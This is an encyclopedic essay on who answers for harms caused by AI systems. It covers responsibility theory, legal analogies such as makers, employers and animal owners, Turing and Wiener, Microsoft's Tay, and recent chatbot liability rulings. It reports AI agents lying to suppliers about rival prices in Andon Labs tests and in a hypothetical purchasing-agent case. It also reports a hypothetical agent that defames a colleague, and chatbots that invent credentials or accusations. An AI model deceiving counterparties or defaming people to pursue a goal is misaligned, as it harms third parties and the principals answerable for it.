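# Human accountability for what AI systems do, and where it breaks down

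## What accountability means, and who is answerable for an AI system

Human accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of making people and organisations answer for what AI systems do. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, or a chatbot gives a customer false information, the person harmed looks for whoever built the system, trained it, owns it or was running it at the time. The practice is fair and useful only if those people had some control over the system and could foresee what it might do, if others can identify and reach them, and if having to answer changes how they behave. It is less clear that these conditions hold for a firm that makes or runs an AI agent than for a firm that makes kettles. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without anyone approving each step. Some philosophers argue that such systems create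 responsibility gaps, which are harms that seem to call for blame although nobody deserves it.

Part of the difficulty is that English speakers use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" almost interchangeably, even though a person can be one of these for an AI system's conduct without being the others.

### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, recounts this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and notes that citizens now hold the authorities to account, rather than kings their subjects. Bovens thinks the term has become too vague to be of much use, "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he defines it narrowly, as a relationship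 between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A forum is whoever is entitled to question the actor. It may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist, and it need not be the actor's employer. The consequences range from a fine to a ruined career, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can only expose a failing and recommend a remedy, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens includes consequences, arguing that without a possible sanction the actor is only supplying information.

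This rules out much of what AI companies call accountability. A laboratory that publishes a safety report on its new model has been transparent, which helps any forum that later questions it. But it has not accounted to anyone unless a particular body can question it about the report and act on the answers. Consulting the public before a launch does not count either, because accountability in this sense concerns what an actor has already done.

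### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing compensation

The sentence "the laboratory is responsible for the accident" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The laboratory may have caused the accident. It may have had a duty to prevent the accident because of its role. It may be liable, meaning legally obliged to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Or it may be morally responsible, meaning a fitting target of praise or blame.

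Causation is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. An accident usually has many causes in this sense, and none of them has to be the main one. To be morally responsible, an actor must have been a cause, had a practical choice about it, and been able to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or of the ordinary care that people owe each other.

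A person can cause harm without being blameworthy, legally liable or accountable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* mentions young children, who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for blame. If a toddler causes a burn by pulling a pan off the stove, nobody condemns, sues or investigates the toddler. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect is just as blameless.

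A man who walks past a stranger drowning in shallow water deserves blame, even though he did not put the stranger there and ordinarily no forum can summon him to explain himself. He probably owes no compensation either. Common law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, impose no general duty to rescue in tort, the branch of law that lets people claim a remedy from those who wrong them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*). Some philosophers would say that he still played a causal role. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter on the responsibility gap, holds that moral responsibility always requires some causal role, in a broad sense of "causal". On that view, if he is to blame, his failure to act must count as part of the cause.

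A party can also be liable without having caused the harm, deserving blame or having any conduct of its own to explain. For example, a company that merges with a chemical works may inherit liability for a leak that happened years earlier. Likewise, the head of a public agency who presents sound accounts to the auditors every year is accountable, although she has harmed nobody, deserves no blame and owes nothing. She still has to appear, answer questions and accept the verdict, which may well be favourable.

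Sometimes a person deserves blame but escapes accountability because nobody can find them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a walker who steps in chewing gum. Somebody shouldn't have dropped it, but that person is long gone. The walker doesn't know who it was, and better evidence would solve that problem. Evidence wouldn't resolve a responsibility gap, if one exists, because there would be nobody who deserved the blame.

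Lawyers divide liability further, by what the claimant has to prove. Negligence is failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Courts judge care by what a reasonable person would have done, so sincere effort is no defence. In the leading case, a farmer tried to stop his hayrick from catching fire, but made the danger worse and burned his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best and still held him liable. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they caused, however careful they were. The usual example is the law of defective products. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues point out that it attributes an existing wrong rather than being a separate one, so the employee must first have committed a wrong.

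### Who shapes an AI system between training and use

Several people or firms may work on an AI system before anyone uses it. The developer is the firm or person that builds and trains the model. The developer of a language model first trains it to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then adjusts it using examples of good answers and scores for its behaviour, and then tests it. Often a second firm adapts the model to a particular trade. This firm writes standing instructions, may train the model further on its own data, and connects it to tools such as an email account or a payment system.

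The deployer, or operator, is the firm or person that puts the system to use for its own purposes. It sets the goals and decides which actions need a human's approval. It may also assign someone as an overseer, to supervise the system and step in when it errs. The user is whoever gives the system a task or talks to it, and may be an employee or a member of the public. One party can fill several of these roles. A laboratory that runs its own model as a customer service agent, for example, is both developer and deployer.

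Several of these people act less as authors of the system than as mentors, who shape its behaviour by training, correction or example instead of writing each rule. The difference matters for accountability. If a programmer writes an instruction to order milk whenever stock falls below twenty litres, and the program orders too much, someone can find that line and work out who wrote it. In machine learning, the developer chooses data and a measure of success. An algorithm then repeatedly runs the model, scores its output and slightly adjusts a vast set of internal numbers to make a better score more likely. The result is a set of tendencies, which also govern how the model responds to situations that never came up in training. None of those numbers can be read as a rule such as "do not lie to suppliers", and developers learn what a model will do largely by trying it out.

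A firm can add "be honest with suppliers" to the agent's standing instructions, but whether the model follows that rule, and how it interprets "honest" during a negotiation, still depends on its training.

Such tendencies can change from one version of a model to the next without anyone deliberately adding or removing them. Andon Labs is a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run real and simulated businesses. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, falsely told a supplier in a simulation that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Anthropic's earlier models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had behaved in much the same way, but Opus 4.8 had largely stopped doing so.

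### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers call a system autonomous when it acts without step-by-step direction. Lawyers now use the word in a similar way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, defined AI in a draft statement as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *UKJT consultation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the drafters had in mind an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and a user with limited ability to control the output.

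In moral philosophy, autonomy means self-government, the capacity to weigh reasons, adopt principles as one's own, and act on them or refuse. A soldier under close orders has little autonomy in the engineer's sense, but keeps moral autonomy and can disobey an unlawful command. An AI agent may run for months without asking anyone's permission and still lack moral autonomy. Porter and colleagues think that present systems do lack it, because they cannot choose to act differently. Most philosophers agree that these systems lack moral autonomy, though some base this on a lack of consciousness or understanding.

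The two senses are easy to confuse. A company that says its agent "decided" to send a message is right in the engineer's sense, but a listener may take this to mean that the decision and the blame belong to the machine. Porter and colleagues warn that firms can hide behind a system's complexity and independence in this way.

### The purchasing agent

Andon Labs opened the Andon Café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an AI agent in charge, according to *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report (Brooks, 2026). The staff told the agent, which is nicknamed Mona and powered by Google's Gemini, to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself. It opened accounts with wholesalers and ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon's technical staff said this happened because the model can take only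 a limited amount of text into account at once, so it loses track of older orders. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, and a software firm adapts it into a purchasing agent that can compare prices, place orders and write to suppliers. A café chain subscribes and puts one manager in charge of the agent, and she tells it to cut supply costs by a tenth. The agent writes to the chain's bakery, falsely claiming that a rival has offered the same bread for a fifth less. Afraid of losing the account, the bakery lowers its price and loses money on every delivery for months. Nobody at the laboratory, the software firm or the chain asked the agent to lie, and nobody read the message before it was sent.

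The lie is the most realistic part. Brooks reports that an agent in one of Andon's earlier vending-machine trials misled suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later simulation in which another Anthropic model invented competitors' quotes.

If the manager had written the message herself, knowing it was false, few people would doubt that she deserved blame. The bakery could sue her for deceit, the chain would probably be vicariously liable, and head office could call her in and dismiss her. Because the agent wrote it, several parties could be answerable.

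| Party | Part in the message | Ground on which it might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (developer) | Trained the model, including its readiness to bluff | Negligence in training or testing; strict liability, if the law treats the model as a defective product |
| Software firm | Wrote the standing instructions and let the agent send messages unread | Negligence in design; breach of its contract with the chain |
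| Café chain (deployer) | Chose to use the agent, and gained from the cheaper bread | Responsibility for statements sent in its name; negligence in running the agent; vicarious liability, if a court likened the agent to an employee |
| Manager (overseer and user) | Set the target and did not check the messages | Failure in a duty of her job, if she had the time and means to carry it out |
| The agent | Composed and sent the message | None in current law, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person |

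Causation does not narrow the list, because the training, the adaptation, the subscription and the manager's instruction were each necessary to produce the message, and so each counts as a cause. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, would look first at that chain of events. He told the Law Gazette that in practice there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", and that in most real examples the use of the AI, or sometimes the decision not to use it, causes the harm.

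Much also depends on which wrong the bakery alleges. The final version of the statement covers deceit, negligent misstatement and defamation, among other subjects, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, a notice from a set of barristers' chambers. Deceit is the most obvious fit, but it normally requires someone who knew that what was said was false or did not care whether it was true, and no human knew that the agent had said it. For negligent misstatement, carelessness is enough, but the bakery would also have to show that someone owed it a duty of care. Only the rival bakery could sue for defamation, and only if the message had damaged its reputation, for instance by claiming that its bread had made people ill.

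The parties also differ in whom they have to answer to. The bakery can sue the chain. The chain can question its manager, and its contract with the software firm allows it to demand an explanation from the firm. The laboratory has no contract with the bakery and may never learn that the message existed.

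## Why makers, teachers and owners have been held to account

People harmed by a child, an employee, a dog or a collapsing house have often demanded payment from someone who was not there when it happened. Courts and lawmakers have dealt with such demands for thousands of years, and most arguments about who should answer for an AI system borrow from their decisions. Makers have answered for what they made, parents and employers for people under their direction, and owners for their animals and, in ancient Rome, for their slaves.

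### Makers and authors

The Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws from about 1750 BC, prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder had chosen the design and materials, and the owner could hardly inspect the inside of a wall. Penalties are milder now, but makers are still held to account for much the same reasons. They make the decisions that determine how safe a thing is, and they usually know more about it than the people who use it.

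In common law countries, injured consumers long found it hard to sue anyone but the seller they had a contract with. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty of care to someone who had bought nothing from it. May Donoghue said that she fell ill after drinking ginger beer a friend had bought her, and that the bottle had a decomposed snail in it. The glass was opaque, so nobody between the factory and the drinker could have checked the contents.

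A claimant like Donoghue still had to prove carelessness, but later product liability laws dropped that requirement. Turner's *Responsibility for AI*, a chapter of *Robot Rules*, cites the European directive of 1985, which treated a firm as a producer even if it only presented itself as one by putting its name or trademark on the goods. A producer could still escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on the market, or that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. Those defences are harder to apply to a model that a second firm trains further after the laboratory has sold access to it than to a finished object.

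Writers and publishers have had more protection than manufacturers. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book, and an American appeal court refused to hold the publisher liable. Yet a few years earlier, as Turner notes, the same court had held the publisher of a faulty aircraft landing procedure strictly liable. The judges in *Winter* explained that a pilot's chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book. A computer program is both a text that somebody wrote and a tool that people rely on, so both lines of cases could apply to it.

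### Parents, teachers and employers

The French Civil Code, in the version that Turner quotes, made people liable for damage done by "persons for whom he is responsible". Parents, and craftsmen who answered for their apprentices, could avoid liability by proving that they could not have prevented the act, so liability depended on control. The Code has been more lenient towards schoolteachers since 1937, because the claimant has to prove that the teacher was at fault. The courts, however, became stricter with parents. In 1997 France's highest civil court stopped accepting proof of good supervision as a defence, so a father could owe damages for something he had no chance to stop. Common law countries mostly hold parents liable only for their own carelessness, such as leaving a loaded gun within a child's reach.

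Under either approach, the parents of a healthy thirty-year-old fraudster owe his victims nothing, even if they raised him badly. They no longer control him and, just as important, his victims can now sue him and he can deserve the blame himself. The makers of an AI system may also lose control of it, but the system does not become a person who can be sued or deserve blame in their place.

Employers are held liable for what their employees do because they direct the work, choose the staff, keep the profits and can usually pay. They stop being liable when an employee acts for private ends. An English judge said in 1834 that a master was not liable for a servant who was "going on a frolic of his own". Where a frolic begins has been disputed ever since. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), which Turner cites, the House of Lords held a company liable after the warden of its boarding house abused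 the boys in his care. The company did not want this to happen, but it had entrusted the boys to him, and he abused them while looking after them. In 2020, however, the UK Supreme Court refused to hold the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for an auditor who leaked his colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge against the firm.

The purchasing agent that lied to the bakery had no personal motive. It was trying to get cheaper bread for the café chain, as the chain wanted. If a court treated the agent like an employee, as some lawyers now propose, the chain could hardly argue that the lie was a "frolic", the legal term for something an employee does for their own purposes and outside their job. The closest equivalent would be an agent pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

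### Owners of animals and slaves

At common law, a person who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only if he knew that dog was dangerous, typically because it had already attacked someone. Many legislatures have since replaced the rule for dogs, but the reason for it was that everybody knows tigers are dangerous, whereas an owner may have no reason to worry about a dog until it first bites. An AI model that has lied to suppliers in published tests is like a dog that has already bitten someone, because there is now reason to know it is dangerous.

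Under Roman law, the owner of an ox that gored a passer-by had to pay for the damage or hand over the ox. But if a captive bear escaped and mauled someone, the victim could not bring the same claim against the former owner, because a wild animal that regained its freedom belonged to nobody. Losing control of an animal completely could therefore leave its owner better off than losing control for a moment. Roman magistrates filled part of the gap with an edict against keeping bears, lions and other dangerous animals beside a public road. Under England's Animals Act 1971, by contrast, the keeper of an escaped tiger remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one.

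Roman law also treated slaves as property, although they were people who could understand what they did and deserve blame for it. If a slave stole or caused damage, the victim sued the owner, who could either pay the ordinary damages or surrender the slave. William Buckland's *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908, reissued 2010), in its chapter on delicts by slaves, traces this rule to an earlier right of victims to take revenge on the wrongdoer, which money was first paid to buy off.

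The Roman jurist Gaius defended letting owners surrender a slave instead of paying for the slave's wrongdoing, because it would be unjust for the wrong to cost the owner more than the slave was worth. Owners who had known of the wrong and let it happen lost this option and had to pay in full. If the slave was sold, the buyer became liable, and a freed slave became personally liable. Surrender limited the owner's losses by putting the slave in the hands of an angry stranger. It also depended on the owner losing something by the handover. A café chain that gave the bakery a copy of its purchasing software would lose nothing, because it could keep running its own copy.

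### From written programs to taught machines

Early computing fitted the author pattern well because a person wrote every instruction. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace had already written that Charles Babbage's proposed computing machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, questioned that view in 1950. He had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried.

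Turing then suggested that a programmer could build an intelligent machine by writing a program that imitated a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that imitated an adult's, and then educating it. The teacher would send signals for reward and punishment, and a punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing thought this would be too slow by itself, so the teacher would also need to give the machine orders in some language. He had tried to teach one such machine and admitted that his methods were "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a success.

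Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone using a computer for calculation, by contrast, aims for a clear picture of its state at every step. A laboratory that trains a language model in 2026 is in a position close to the teacher's. A teacher who can partly predict a pupil but can't see inside it is more like a parent than a builder, though Turing wasn't writing about blame.

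Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960), was an IBM program that played checkers. It reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weighting of factors would best have matched the winning ones, and used the new weights in later play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

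Wiener's point was that control requires information as well as power, so people can lose control of a machine even if it does not disobey them. A patient with ataxia may have good muscles and still fall over, because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know that they should switch it off until it is too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also thought that slave owners had faced a version of the problem, because they wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and in his view nobody can be completely both.

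Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by the programmer's rules. He never changed his mind. Samuel (1981), in comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings" and pointed out that in 1952 Wiener himself had described the danger of machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

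Samuel and Wiener could both be right about the checkers program. Its only aim was the one Samuel gave it, but he could not have predicted its next move. Samuel's argument explains why people should look for a human when something goes wrong, rather than blame the machine. But it does not show that the human could have foreseen or prevented the outcome, which Wiener doubted.

Samuel might have called the lie to the bakery a subsidiary intention, since it served the manager's goal of cutting costs. But he required such intentions to follow from rules the programmer specified. Developers of current models specify a training procedure, which produces a tendency to bluff that nobody wrote in and that may disappear in one version and return in another. In this respect, the systems of 2026 look more like Wiener's description than Samuel's.

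### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. It learned from the messages people sent it. According to *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016), Tay at first only repeated offensive statements that users fed it, but soon began making them without prompting. Within 24 hours it had called the Holocaust "made up" and said that black people should be in concentration camps.

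Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed Tay's offensive tweets on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company said it had filtered Tay's output, tested it with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. It apologised and kept Tay offline. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, identifies the writer as Peter Lee, the company's head of research. Lee accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which covers only the failure to foresee the attack and leaves the attackers responsible for the tweets.

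Much of the press blamed the attackers as well. Scherer, who was then writing an article on AI regulation, found this surprising, since anyone who knew Twitter could have guessed what would happen. He had some sympathy for designers, because rules of politeness vary with the situation and the culture, and a system that cannot learn bad things may not learn good ones either. But he thought that putting the blame mainly on whoever taught the system was unworkable. Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, and a bad habit might come from thousands of small contributions by different people, some of whom might not know that a machine was learning from them. He expected the law to give developers a duty to guard their systems against corruption.

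Microsoft's forum, in Bovens's terms, was the general public, which could embarrass the company but not summon it. Microsoft did not have to answer to a court, and Scherer doubted that anyone Tay had insulted would sue. The company still explained what had gone wrong and started work on the vulnerability, a response nobody could have got from the crowd that taught Tay.

### The argument from five conditions

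Control and foresight make it fair to blame someone. Blaming a person is unfair if they could not have made the harm less likely, either by acting differently beforehand or by stepping in. Control can be partial: a parent has some control over a six-year-old without choosing the child's words. Foresight is also necessary, which is why the adult who unwittingly set off an explosion was blameless. But the person need only have been able to anticipate harm of roughly that kind. A laboratory meets this condition if it could have predicted that a model under pressure to save money might deceive suppliers, even if it could not have predicted the particular lie to the bakery.

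Accountability also requires identity, meaning that others can tell which person or firm had this control and foresight. A walker who steps in chewing gum has been wronged but cannot tell who dropped it. Reach means that once others know who the party is, they can find it, question it and penalize it. A fraudster with a known name and an address in an uncooperative country can be identified but not reached. Finally, holding the party to account must affect how it or others in the same position behave. Otherwise it may satisfy the victim's wish for an explanation, but it does not protect future victims.

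If a person or firm meets all five conditions, there is a strong case for holding them to account for the harm, because doing so is fair, possible and useful. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers still disagree about what moral responsibility requires, including whether it requires free will and whether only humans can be morally responsible. A strict sceptic about free will would deny that control and foresight are enough for blame, but would say the same about a driver who runs a red light, so the objection is not specific to AI.

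Blame depends heavily on control and foresight, but compensation depends less on them, because someone has to bear a loss once it has happened, and it may be fairer for a careful manufacturer to bear it than for a stranger. A further ground for requiring compensation is the benefit principle, which holds that whoever profits from an activity should also bear the losses it causes. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré held that people who seek a gain must accept the cost of the risks that come with it. Jane Stapleton, a scholar of product liability, suggested that many people share the moral view that an enterprise should "pay its way" even for bad luck it could not avoid. Turner quotes both in explaining strict liability.

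The benefit principle does not depend on control or foresight. Even if the café chain had tested its agent thoroughly and watched it closely, the chain would still have had cheap bread at the bakery's expense. But benefits spread widely. The chain's customers may also have gained a little from cheaper sandwiches, and nobody thinks they owe the bakery money. The principle works better if it applies only to those who run an activity for gain. Even then, it gives no reason to charge a researcher who releases a model for free, and although it can justify making someone pay compensation, it cannot justify blaming them.

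### What a mentor lacks

A programmer who writes every rule is the clearest case of an author. A mentor meets some of the conditions less fully, and how much less depends on who the mentor is.

| Condition | Programmer who writes each rule | Laboratory that trains a model | Users who teach a system by talking to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Decides what each rule does | Chooses the data and the scoring, but cannot set each tendency directly | Each user has a slight influence |
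| Foresight | Can read the code, though a long program may still surprise | Has to infer behaviour from tests | May not know that the system is learning |
| Identity | Records often show who wrote a line | The firm is known, its employees' separate shares often are not | Often numerous and anonymous |
| Reach | Usually through an employer | A company with assets and an address | Poor |
| Effect | Can correct the faulty line | Can retrain or withdraw the model, but the fault may come back | One user's better manners change little |

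The laboratory's weak points are control and foresight, but comparing it to a parent makes it look more helpless than it is. Parents do not choose their child's genes, and they cannot test the child in ten thousand situations before letting it out of the house. Turing compared the design of his child machine to heredity, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. A laboratory does both the designing and the judging, and it can decide not to release a bad version. Its inability to interpret the model's internal numbers does limit it, but it chose to sell the model despite that limit.

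A firm or person that takes on an already trained system is in a worse position, because the system has tendencies that they did not choose and often cannot examine. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an article by scholars of language, law and computing, describes an agent that has adapted to its owner for years. It overhears the owner complaining about a colleague, logs on to Twitter and ruins the colleague's reputation with lies. The owner had authorised it to tweet, and the manufacturer had designed it. The article concludes that the cause is almost certainly both the agent's design and its experience with the owner, in proportions that nobody may be able to work out. This is mainly a problem for dividing the blame, since the colleague can still find both the owner and the manufacturer.

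### Nissenbaum's warning

In 1996, when most software consisted of rules that people had written, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that accountability was already weakening. She thought of accountable people as those who step forward to answer for harm that is their fault, and she feared that in a computerised society nobody would, sometimes out of real confusion and sometimes to avoid trouble. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987.

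Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. One barrier is "many hands": so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find the faulty contribution and identify who made it. Machine learning makes this worse because a firm may build on a model that another company trained, and many people contributed to that model too.

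Her second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards, which amounts to denying that anyone could have foreseen or controlled them. In 1996 this was often a transparent excuse. It is more plausible for machine learning, because a model that works from statistical patterns will always make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Its developers can describe each missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent, although people decided that 6 per cent was acceptable. Better debugging tools can also make an error that once seemed inevitable look like sloppy work.

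The remaining barriers are blaming the computer and what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now sometimes scapegoat the human user instead, citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving feature. Ownership without liability is the software industry's practice of claiming strong property rights in its products while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the harm they do. This limits reach and contradicts the benefit principle, because the owner profits while the victim bears the loss.

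Cooper and colleagues attribute all these barriers to the way firms produce and sell software, not to the nature of computers. They argue that tracing a harm back through a chain of models is a solvable technical problem. Where the tracing fails, they favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. That party would then have a reason to take great care, and victims would not bear the losses from "bad luck".

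## How the law now attributes AI output to companies

By 2024, users of MyCity, New York City's chatbot for advising people on running a business, had noticed that some of its advice was illegal. According to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), it told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and dismiss employees for reporting sexual harassment. Nobody at City Hall had written these answers, but people could tell that the city was the one to ask about them without tracing the fault through a chain of models, because the city had chosen to offer the chatbot, had put its name on it and could correct it or switch it off.

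Farrar describes a proposal by three researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. They class the MyCity chatbot as a Pomeranian because it does little harm and has a clear owner, who must fix its mistakes and compensate anyone they hurt. But compensation is uncertain, because American law often protects governments from lawsuits over mistaken advice. A shopkeeper fined for following the chatbot might recover nothing. Even where the city is not liable, it is still accountable, because it would have to explain itself to reporters, council members and voters.

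Companies seldom have that protection. People harmed by a company's AI usually argue either that the output was the company's own statement or that the system was a defective product. California has also barred defendants from using the defense that the AI acted on its own.

### The company's own words

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

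Moffatt won his claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, and a loss he suffered because he reasonably relied on it. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) defends the result by comparing AI with human staff. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, so excusing it when a machine writes the summaries would reward it for replacing those people.

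The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but judges elsewhere have reasoned similarly. Kanzlei Dr. Bahr, a German law firm, expected a similar result under German law, though many details were unsettled. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds such a result in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's judgment of 12 May 2026.

The defendant in Hamm was a cosmetic medicine practice run by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked, the practice's chatbot said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the practice argued that no human decision lay behind the answers because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities. It also argued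 that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error, and that it could not have foreseen the error because the texts it had supplied to the chatbot were accurate.

The court rejected all of this. It held that a business is responsible for a chatbot's statements to customers if it puts the system into operation and has enough influence over it. The practice had shown its influence after the association complained, when it instructed the chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges did not think foresight was necessary, but added that the practice should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and the chatbot to invent an answer. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

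The evidence of control is good for this case but does not generalize far. A filter for one word prevents one kind of falsehood, once somebody has thought of it, but does not show that a business can prevent every false answer. The court also left open what should happen when a user provokes an error with a leading question.

A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. When someone searched for a certain publishing house together with the German word for "scam", a combination Google's autocomplete suggested, the Overview began with "Yes". It then accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps and linked it to unrelated firms. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

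In LG München I (2026), the court applied a German rule that anyone who interferes with another's rights can be ordered to stop, whether or not they were at fault. An operator that only helps people find other people's pages doesn't have to act until it learns of an obvious violation. The court did not extend this leniency to Google's AI Overviews, because the AI had generated new text with claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the court held Google responsible for the text as its own statement.

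Google argued that it deserved the same protection as any search engine. German courts had granted that protection because the internet would be unusable without search engines, and because their operators cannot check what strangers publish. The Munich judges replied that people can navigate the internet using links alone, and that Google can compare its summary with the pages it draws on. Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that publishers are liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it, and that Overviews would be of little use if readers had to check every source.

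The offending text had stopped appearing by the time of the hearing, which Google attributed to machine learning. Google said there was no longer any danger of repetition, but it had not given a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. Free speech did not help Google much either. The lack of a human author weakened its case, because the court gave the Overview's opinions less weight than a person's on the grounds that they came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction.

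The court also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher would have nobody to sue over a falsehood that took some investigation to establish. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, since they had never made the accusations. The judges treated this gap as a reason to hold Google liable. An order to stop publishing a falsehood does not depend on blame, so it avoids an objection that philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps might raise, that a victim's need for a defendant does not make anyone blameworthy.

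Google said in June that it would appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) adds earlier rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees the German courts converging. In September a court in Aachen followed the Munich court. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the Aachen case. Google's AI Mode, a search feature that answers questions in full paragraphs, had confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed the other man's criminal conviction to him. The doctor complained to Google twice, without success. The judges remarked that Google could have put his objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false.

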